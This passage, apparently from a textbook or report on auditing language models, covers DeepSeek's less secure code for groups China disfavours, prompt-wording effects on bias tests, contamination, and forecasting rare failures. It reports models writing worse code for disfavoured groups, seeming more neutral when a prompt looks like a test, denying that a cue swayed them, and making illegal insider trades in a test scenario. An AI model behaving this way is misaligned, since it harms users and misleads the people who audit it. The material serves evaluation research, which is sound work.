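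*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers assigned seven models personas that differed in gender, country or occupation, gave them ordinary programming tasks, and analysed 30.7 million programs. In the raw results, country produced the widest spread in the form of the code in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. The researchers then shuffled the results among the personas within each task 1,000 times to measure how much spread would appear if the personas had no effect. The real spread across countries was typically no wider than the shuffled one. Each country had relatively few programs, so its average varied more by chance. The occupation effect remained after this check, but it was tiny.

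Eren and colleagues did not test DeepSeek or measure security, so their result doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's. But the same shuffling would work on CrowdStrike's 121 settings, and would show how often meaningless labels produce a gap as large as the gap for Tibet.

Pooling the customers would help even more. If the reconstruction is right, Tibet appears with all 12 generic customers, which gives 3,000 answers to compare with 3,000 for the same customers without a place. The naive standard error of the pooled gap would be about 1.1 points, so an average gap of 4 points would be easy to detect. The number of comparisons would also fall from 120 to eight, one for each place or group. But there are only 50 tasks, so if the effect of Tibet varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true standard error would be at least $15/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$ points.

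CrowdStrike may have pooled its results in this way, since it states that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. Publishing those averages would have supported the claim much better than publishing the result from one striking setting.

### What refusals do to the remaining answers

A refusal contains no code, so the grader has nothing to score. Counting refusals as secure would make the model look safer than it is. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the requests the model accepts may be harder or easier than those it declines.

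Suppose that an auditor sends 1,000 easy tasks, for which 5% of the code is vulnerable, and 1,000 hard ones, for which 35% is. If the model answers everything, the overall rate is 20%. These invented cases show what happens when it refuses 45% of the requests without writing any worse code:

| Refusals | Answers left (easy / hard) | Vulnerable answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 | 20.0% |
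| Mostly easy tasks | 300 / 800 | 295 | 26.8% |
| Mostly hard tasks | 800 / 300 | 145 | 13.2% |

So refusals alone can create a difference about as large as the one for Tibet, or hide one. If 45% of the answers are missing and 25% of the rest contain vulnerable code, the rate with no refusals could have been anywhere from 14%, if all the missing code had been secure, to 59%, if it had all been vulnerable. An auditor should therefore report the secure, vulnerable and refused answers separately for each task, and compare settings task by task.

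The September figures suggest that CrowdStrike left refusals out of its percentages. Tom's Hardware gives a rate of 42.1% for a control system run by the Islamic State. No whole number of answers out of 250 gives that rate, since 105 is 42.0% and 106 is 42.4%. However, 40 out of 95 does, and DeepSeek refused 61% of requests that mentioned the Islamic State, which would leave about 97 of the 250. The largest published effect may therefore rest on fewer than 100 answers, though the match is not proof.

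The Tibet result probably does not have this problem. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post as saying that DeepSeek rejected requests outright only for the Islamic State and Falun Gong. The 27.2% figure is also exactly 68 out of 250.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when it refused a request that mentioned Falun Gong, it had often drafted a detailed plan first, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The evidence shows that the refusals come from the model itself rather than from an outside filter, but it doesn't show that somebody installed a mechanism to cause them, as the name suggests. *R1dacted* (2025) sent 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 showed similar behaviour, but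 much less often.

### Why would Tibet make code worse?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern but offers a hypothesis. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow the party's positions. That training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association may have spread to unrelated tasks such as coding. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

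NIST (2025), the American standards agency, provides evidence for the first step. It found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models, but that result does not concern code. Another explanation, which Slashdot quotes from the Post, is that the training data contained less or worse code connected with places such as Tibet.

The Islamic State result fits a general negative association better than a specifically Chinese one, since governments everywhere oppose the group. The list of phrases is not much help in deciding between the explanations, because it includes neither mainland China nor a small place without political significance in Beijing, such as Bhutan. If code for Bhutan were as insecure as code for Tibet, limited training data would be the more likely cause.

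A follow-up experiment provides even weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers asked for a complete web application for Uyghurs, with several sensitive terms in the prompt, and found severe flaws every time. In one case, anyone could open the administration page. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. But the two requests differed in more than one respect, so the comparison illustrates a bad result but can't establish whether the political words caused it.

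Some people went well beyond the evidence. Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. The OECD entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, which uses an AI-written summary of press reports from September 2025, classifies the case as realised harm, although the audit did not show that anyone had used the insecure code.

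CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits from warnings about insecure AI-written code. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it does not make the results wrong.

### Tests on later models

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the audit on a later DeepSeek model. The nearest attempt is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested five models in May 2026, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used the same opening sentence as CrowdStrike and 27 endings, including a financial institution in Tibet and a Falun Gong organisation. It reports changes in code security only for a United States federal agency, so its results neither confirm nor refute the Tibet finding.

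Compared with a prompt that named no customer, the agency prompt raised the vulnerability score by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score did not change for Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Refusals were again a problem, and Booz Allen's technical appendix says it could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 tests it ran. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 endings, each combination had seven or eight answers, far too few to distinguish a 5% change from none. In one published example, V4-Pro declined a Falun Gong request after noting in its reasoning that China bans the group, so that behaviour has persisted in some form.

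Booz Allen says it has no proof of deliberate flaws and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment, yet it recommends banning Chinese models from government work. The firm sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out.

Results for one copy of a model may not apply to another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to China-related questions differed from those of other models, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not show this difference. Models trained on DeepSeek's answers vary too. CrowdStrike often found stronger biases in the smaller version of R1 than in the original. By contrast, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the company CTGT trained on answers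 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its answer about Uyghur detention camps acknowledged evidence that V4 Flash's answer had denied.

In October 2026, the security company Hirundo reported a test of Qwen3-Coder, the model with the largest change in Booz Allen's study. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives vulnerability rates of 70% for applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% for those written for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) gives this 11-point gap as a 19% relative increase. The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. This suggests that developers can repair such a fault once an audit finds it, but a successful repair doesn't show whether uneven training data, political training or a deliberate choice caused the fault.

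## When the wording or the look of a test changes the result

CrowdStrike opened every prompt with the same sentence, so its audit can't show whether the gap for Tibet would remain with a different opening. This is a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designer claims. An auditor can collect thousands of matched pairs, find a gap far too large to be due to chance, and still misread it. The audit is measuring the wording if a harmless rewording of the prompt changes the results as much as changing the attribute does.

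### Early results on formatting and paraphrase

Early evidence came from tests of accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options. They ran 53 classification tasks in ten random layouts each. The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but the median better reflects what an ordinary tester would have seen.

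Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for the choice of layout, so adding questions does not expose the problem.

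Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks while varying the wording of the instructions. They used roughly 200 paraphrases for many of the tasks and collected 6.5 million answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Google's Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

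Those examples are extremes. Two hundred paraphrases make almost 20,000 pairs, and Mizrahi and colleagues scored each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so chance contributes to the worst disagreements. But chance does not explain all of them, because the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases.

### How much of the problem is in the grading

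All of those models are now obsolete, and later work suggests that part of the problem was in the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven newer models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring rules. For example, if a model answers "Yes" to one wording and "I would invite her" to another, a rule that accepts only "yes" counts the second answer as a failure, although the decision is the same. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied substantially less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

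But a grading model's own instructions can also be reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a grader can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual answers when someone rephrases the question. The auditor has to separate this effect from the grader's ordinary inconsistency. If a grader reverses 4% of its verdicts when given identical instructions twice, and 10% when given reworded ones, the wording accounts for roughly 6 points. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that an equally valid rephrasing can reverse a conclusion about which model is better, as happened in some of the grading tests with PromptEval.

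Wording also affects larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested models, including four open ones with 70 to 120 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. Scoring each answer option by the best of several paraphrases narrowed the gaps between the two languages, so some of the apparent difference in ability came from phrasing. Paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, so any rewording has to apply equally to every option.

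A more recent study adds little about current systems because it tested older models. In *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, posted in September 2026, Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on three kinds of reasoning question. They conclude that rewording can help as well as harm. Claude's score rose from 40% to 82% on puzzles about the order of objects, while GPT-4's fell from 70% to 56% on questions about coloured objects. Each task had only 40 original questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and some may simply have made the puzzles easier. "Bias" in this study means rates of false positives and other errors, not unequal treatment of people.

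### Prompts that look like a bias test

The wording of a bias audit can also reveal the purpose of the test. Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, using six open models. Their prompts described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and came in four versions: with or without an explicit instruction, and with or without a mention of gender. They measured which pronouns each model was likely to use for the person.

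Their score compares the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" under two versions of a prompt:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

The score is 0 if the two versions give identical probabilities and 1 if the probabilities do not overlap. If one version gives "he" 60%, "she" 20% and "they" 20%, and the other gives 20%, 20% and 60%, the score is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they".

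Most models averaged about 0.5 across both kinds of change. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, with scores around 0.6, although it barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, so a model could appear more neutral in a test than in ordinary use.

These scores overstate what a harmless rewording does. In one task, the version that doesn't mention gender asks for the first word that comes to mind, while the other asks for a "gendered pronoun". Those are different questions, and a person would answer them differently too. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to auditors, Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published gender-bias tests. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction.

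The effects looked larger when measured by counting written answers than when measured directly from the probabilities. Gao and Kreiss attribute this to small shifts that flip a choice from one pronoun to another. Chance probably also contributes, because $D$ cannot be negative. If a model chose between two pronouns by coin toss, two batches of ten answers would differ by about 0.18 on average, even with identical prompts.

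A model can respond this way without knowing that it is being tested, and Gao and Kreiss explicitly decline to claim that it knows. The training data may contain many bias tests and discussions of them, so a model can learn to associate that style of prompt with neutral answers. Under either explanation, an auditor's results from an obvious test may not hold elsewhere.

Psychologists have a similar problem when participants guess the purpose of an experiment, so they disguise it by adding unrelated questions. An auditor can do the same, or place the comparison inside an ordinary task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) runs its hiring tests in a simple setting and in a realistic one that names a real employer and describes the job's location and the company's culture. If the gap between candidates changes from one setting to the other, the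 simple test is a poor guide to real recruitment.

### Adding context around the same question

Many developers test their models on BBQ, a public set of questions about social stereotypes. Each ambiguous item has a short passage that mentions two people, followed by a question that the passage doesn't answer, such as which of them is a binge drinker. The right response is that nobody can tell.

Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Benchmark*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn these passages into detailed scenarios with different people in them and, separately, to reword the questions. They gave every combination to eight models and counted how often a model named someone anyway. The table gives the averages.

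| Topic | Passage | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race, religion, nationality | original | 23.8% | 26.6% |
| | new scenario | 48.7% | 54.0% |
| Age, disability, appearance, income | original | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| | new scenario | 55.8% | 60.8% |

Rewording the question added about 3 points on its own, while the new scenario added about 25. Sensitivity to phrasing therefore doesn't fully explain the scenario's effect. Models differed widely. With both changes, Phi-4 went from 7% to 63% on the first group of topics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 6% to 18%.

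Replacing a short passage with a long story about different people is a substantial change, though Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues call their changes minimal. They kept a scenario only if three grading models agreed that it left the question open. Two people who checked a sample disagreed with those models in 11% to 29% of cases, so a few of the scenarios may have answered the question. The measure counts any definite answer, including one that contradicts the stereotype. The result therefore shows that models that avoid a definite answer on familiar BBQ items often give one in longer stories, but not how much more stereotyped their answers become.

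In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change. They used 360 sentence templates with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic tells a customer that "___" has finished a repair, and the model has to fill the gap, which clearly refers to the mechanic, with "he" or "she". The researchers then added a sentence in front that says the customer's car will soon be ready and refers to the customer as "he" or "she". The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's.

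Adding a sentence that referred to a customer by a pronoun changed the answers of all five models. Without it, the choices of four models correlated with common stereotypes about the roles. With it, the correlations mostly disappeared, and the customer's pronoun generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B, control sentences on unrelated subjects, without pronouns, changed the answers less than the sentences with pronouns did.

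If each model just tended to repeat the last pronoun, an auditor could measure that tendency and correct for it. Kumar and colleagues tested 180 pairs of related templates to see whether the answers could come from fixed leanings that the added pronoun only shifted. This explanation failed in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and up to 52% for Phi-4, so for those pairs no general correction would turn the score without context into the score with it.

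The result depended heavily on the order of the two options. Kumar and colleagues counted a pair if the effect appeared with either order. For OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs showed the effect with the masculine pronoun listed first, but only 3% with the feminine pronoun first. All five models were small, and "they" was not an option. The study also had no human comparison, so nobody knows how far the same sentence would sway a reader.

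### Cues that push in opposite directions

Real prompts often contain opinions as well as irrelevant details. For example, a recruiter may tell a model which kind of candidate the company would like to hire. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested how such remarks change a model's choices. They asked models to choose between two options, such as saving a group of young people or a group of old people. They posed each choice without a remark, with a remark favouring the first option, and with the same remark changed to favour the second. The remarks included a user's preference, a supposed survey and an emotional appeal. They tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, with and without reasoning.

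They also ran every prompt without a remark a second time, to measure how far the results drift by chance.

| Test | Average shift from a cue | Average shift from a second run | Significant effects in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas (everyday moral choices) | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

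To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues used odds, the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it. The effect of a cue towards option A is

$$s(A) = \ln\frac{\text{odds of A with the cue}}{\text{odds of A without it}}$$

and the asymmetry is $s(B) - s(A)$. Suppose that a model chooses each group half the time without a cue. A cue for the young raises their share to 60%, and a cue for the old raises theirs to 70%. The effects are 0.41 and 0.85, so the asymmetry is 0.44 in favour of the old. The test without cues would have found no bias at all.

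On the first two tests, about 40% of the settings that looked neutral without a cue had a significant asymmetry. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the figures were 43% for the choice of whom to save and 29% for BBQ.

In Blandfort and colleagues' results, baseline bias weakly predicts asymmetry, accounting for about 16% of the variation across 1,498 settings, although they say that it does not predict it. The direction of the relationship also differed between tests. On BBQ, cues tended to move models away from their original preference more easily than towards it, but when models chose whom to save, cues tended to move them towards it more easily.

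Asking the model whether a cue influenced it cannot replace measuring the effect. In 78% of trials where a choice moved significantly against the cue, the model correctly identified the cue in a follow-up question but said that it had made no difference. Some models' written reasoning also mentioned that the question might be a test, but Blandfort and colleagues consider this a secondary explanation for the pattern.

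Unlike a harmless paraphrase, these cues can express a preference that the user may want the model to follow. The effects persisted when the prompts were rephrased, so they don't depend on one particular wording. They show that a fairness score from neutral prompts may not describe how a model behaves when users express opinions. An auditor who expects such users should include opposite remarks as a factor in the test.

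### Published prompts in the training data

Published test prompts can also enter a model's training data, a separate problem called contamination. The usual worry is that this raises the model's score, as with Anthropic's political prompts. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues suspect that this has happened with BBQ, although their experiment can't distinguish memorisation of the test items from a general preference for short, familiar passages.

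A 2026 experiment suggests that exposure may also make a model look worse. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* used a well-known scenario, published by Scheurer and colleagues in November 2023, in which a model can trade on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, of which 50 were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos sent the original and each variant 100 times to models from the Llama, Mistral, Claude and Qwen families, and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

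Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording and at similar rates with close paraphrases, but almost never with much shorter variants. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording. An auditor who used only the published wording would have concluded that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were generally unsafe in this situation, while one who used only the short variants would have missed the problem.

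Aithos attributes the pattern to the models having seen the published prompt in training, but the experiment does not establish this. Several older models also did worst near the original wording, including some whose training probably ended before the scenario appeared. Aithos suggests that the original may describe the situation in a way that tends to produce the illegal trade. The much shorter variants may also have lost details that matter, such as the pressure on the model to make money. Qwen 3 did about as badly on close paraphrases, so its result doesn't depend on the exact text. Aithos published the work on a blog and a discussion forum, not in a peer-reviewed journal. It also gives conflicting results for Llama 3.3 on longer variants, reporting near-perfect refusals in one passage and high violation rates in another.

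A better test for contamination would compare older and newer models on published prompts and on new prompts that nobody has released:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{published} - \text{unpublished})_{\text{newer}} - (\text{published} - \text{unpublished})_{\text{older}}$$

For example, a model trained before publication might make the illegal trade in 10% of runs on the published prompt and 8% on the new prompts, while a later model does so in 30% and 9%. The gap grows from 2 points to 21, and the published prompt being more provocative wouldn't explain the 19-point increase. The obvious explanation would be that the later model was exposed to the published prompt in training, but the two models also differ in other ways.

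### Building wording into the design

An auditor can deal with most of these problems by treating wording as another factor, which means writing several paraphrases of the instructions and sending both members of each matched pair with every paraphrase. Someone should check the paraphrases before using them. Mizrahi and colleagues found that about 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark were wrong, and about 16% for another. In a hiring audit, for example, asking for "outstanding" candidates instead of "suitable" ones changes the task.

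The second safeguard is a harmless-change control, which alters a detail that shouldn't affect the result. If moving a job candidate's available day from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the invitation rate by 3 points, a 3-point gap between two names isn't evidence of bias. A weekday swap like this would have helped Souani and colleagues, and the sentences without pronouns in Kumar's study served the same purpose.

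With enough harmless changes, the auditor can test statistically whether changing an applicant's name has an unusually large effect. Suppose an audit includes 19 harmless changes, each measured on as many applications as the name change. If the name change were just another harmless change, it would produce the largest of the 20 gaps in results only one time in 20. The comparison is fair only if the changes are of similar size, because replacing a whole sentence may have more effect than replacing a name.

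Auditors should also hold back some wordings for the final run. An auditor who adjusts the prompts after seeing early results can unintentionally choose the versions that show the largest gap. To avoid this, an auditor could write 12 wordings, develop the audit on six, and save the other six for the final run. Keeping those six private also makes later models less likely to be trained on them, but it makes the audit harder for others to check.

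The auditor should then report the average and range of the results, along with the number of wordings tried. The range grows as the auditor tries more wordings. For normally distributed results, the range across 100 wordings is on average about twice as wide as the range across six, even when the model is equally stable. A smaller range may therefore mean only that an auditor tried fewer wordings. When the list of wordings is long, PromptEval can estimate the distribution of results from a fraction of the model calls.

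### A 3-point gap beside a 5-point spread

Suppose an auditor tests two names under six wordings, with a different set of 1,000 applications for each wording. That takes 6 × 1,000 × 2 = 12,000 calls per model. The table shows invented invitation rates for two models that treat name A identically.

| Wording | Name A, both models | Name B, model 1 | Gap, model 1 | Name B, model 2 | Gap, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
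| 1 | 48% | 46% | 2 | 47% | 1 |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 3 | 47% | 6 |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 4 | 48% | 2 |
| 4 | 51% | 48% | 3 | 47% | 4 |
| 5 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 48% | 1 |
| 6 | 52% | 48% | 4 | 48% | 4 |
| Average | 50.5% | 47.5% | 3 | 47.5% | 3 |

The invitation rate for name A varies by 5 points between wordings, more than the average gap of 3 points between the names. Using different wordings for different names would therefore have made the comparison invalid. In model 1, for example, name A gets 48% under wording 1 and name B gets 50% under wording 2, so name B would seem to have the advantage. When both names share a wording, most of its effect cancels out, and name A leads in every pair.

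The relevant spread is between the gaps. In model 1, they range from 2 to 4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If each gap has a standard error of about 1 point, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 100 disagreements, chance alone could explain this variation. In model 2, the gaps range from 1 to 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2. This is about twice what chance would produce, so the wording probably changes how the model treats the names.

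The auditor can calculate the standard error of the average from the spread of the six gaps, just as CrowdStrike could have done with its 50 tasks. This gives 0.37 points for model 1 and 0.82 for model 2. With only six wordings, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from 2.1 to 3.9 points for model 1 and from 0.9 to 5.1 for model 2. Both models favour name A on average, but an auditor who tested model 2 with a single wording could have found a gap of 1 point or 6.

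If the gap averaged 3 points across six wordings but ranged from −4 to 10, the auditor could not tell whether the model favoured either name. The auditor would need to test more wordings, because adding applications under the same six would not reduce the variation between wordings.

### Is an unstable bias still a bias?

A gap can change with the wording and still be real, because its average can differ from zero, as in model 2. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap in callbacks was real even though it was almost twice as large for strong résumés as for weak ones. If the gaps scatter around zero, a sceptic can fairly argue that the model has no real preference and the audit has only found noise.

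Some biases also survive changes much larger than a paraphrase. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts, Japanese companies and résumés in the standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, as the models in Rozado's English-language audit did. The preference persisted even when the prompt told the models to disregard names and gender. An accident of English wording seems unlikely to explain that agreement, though both studies concern hiring and may share other design features.

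Applicants also face the gap from a single wording, not the average over wordings, because an employer usually writes one set of instructions and applies it to everyone. If an employer happened to choose wording 2 for model 2, the gap would be 6 points for all its applicants, even if other employers' wordings gave smaller gaps. A model whose gaps averaged zero could therefore still treat people unequally at every company that used it, favoring one group at some companies and the other group at the rest.

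To estimate the model's effect on applicants in general, the auditor should weight each wording by how many people encounter it. A plain average gives every paraphrase the same weight, including ones nobody would write. If three-quarters of applicants to employers using model 2 faced wording 2 and the rest were spread evenly over the other five, the average gap would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 5.1 points, compared with a plain average of 3.

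## Rare failures, and how repeated attempts can be misused

A few thousand calls are enough to detect a gap of a few percentage points in interview invitations, but they probably won't reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, however carefully the auditor varies the wording. That failure will still reach people once the model answers millions of requests. For this reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* predicts that events developers never observed in testing will become prominent in use.

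### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 prompts, drawn independently from the requests that users make, and finds no failures. If each call fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

To find out how high the failure rate could still be, the auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

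$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The same formula gives the chance that a failure shows up in the test and in later use:

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 3,000 calls | Chance of appearing in a million uses | Expected failures in a million uses |
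|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | almost certain | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | almost certain | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | almost certain | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 63% | 1 |

When a large test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of calls gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate as an exact calculation. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system that turned written requirements into formal engineering models, with no errors remaining in any of 604 cases. Its exact calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, and 3/604 gives the same figure. The bound applies only to the mix of prompts and models tested.

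Finding no failures in a test also doesn't distinguish between very small failure rates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample much too small to contain a failure gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

The 3,000 calls have to be independent for the 0.1% bound to hold. If an auditor sends 100 prompts 30 times each, and 1% of all possible prompts cause a failure every time, the sample will contain none of those prompts 37% of the time. In those cases the audit finds no failures, although the true failure rate is 1%, ten times the bound. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

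Running more calls lowers the bound slowly. To show that failures occur less than once in a million answers, an auditor needs about 3 million calls with no failures, which would cost about $21,600 at the price given earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with grading. Estimating a failure rate takes more calls than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million calls.

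### How close each prompt comes to a failure

Two prompts can both look safe in a single test even if one fails once in 200 answers and the other once in 20 billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures too rare to show up in the test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour in question. An auditor can estimate it by running the same prompt repeatedly.

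Measuring a probability of $10^{-6}$ by repeated sampling takes millions of calls per prompt. In most of their tests on prohibited information, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific sentence that the model should not write and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each token. This takes a single pass through the model but requires access to those probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. It also leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

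From the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred test prompts, they forecast three quantities for a much larger number of prompts. One is the highest elicitation probability that any prompt will have. Another is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The last is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of $n$ prompts gets one answer:

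$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The chance of getting at least one bad answer across many prompts can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

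$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the probability. It is −2.63 for a probability of $10^{-6}$ and −2.22 for a probability of $10^{-4}$.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach a higher score. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. With 1,000 test prompts, those are the top 1% of scores.

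The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions, and the Gumbel distribution is the one that produces this straight line. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory and the analogy make the line plausible, but only a test can show whether it holds for a particular model and behaviour.

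To extend the line, let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. By definition, $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b$$

Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$, rearranging gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The published formula has $\log n - b$ here, which does not follow from the two lines before it and is probably a misprint. The final step turns the score back into a probability:

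$$p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

Suppose the top value is $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The line through these two points has $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$.

| Number of prompts | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1.7% (forecast) |

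Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score. The first increase multiplies the probability by 100, and the last by only about eight. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 99% instead of 0.2%.

Small measurement errors cause larger forecast errors the further the line is extended. If the highest value among 1,000 prompts had been $10^{-4.5}$, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

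### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 prohibited subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

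The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large usually amounted to less than 2 percentage points.

For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because it may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of forecasts. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, did so in 72%, and its underestimates tended to be larger. The many ordinary prompts in the middle of the curve influenced its forecasts, whereas the straight-line method uses only the extreme ones.

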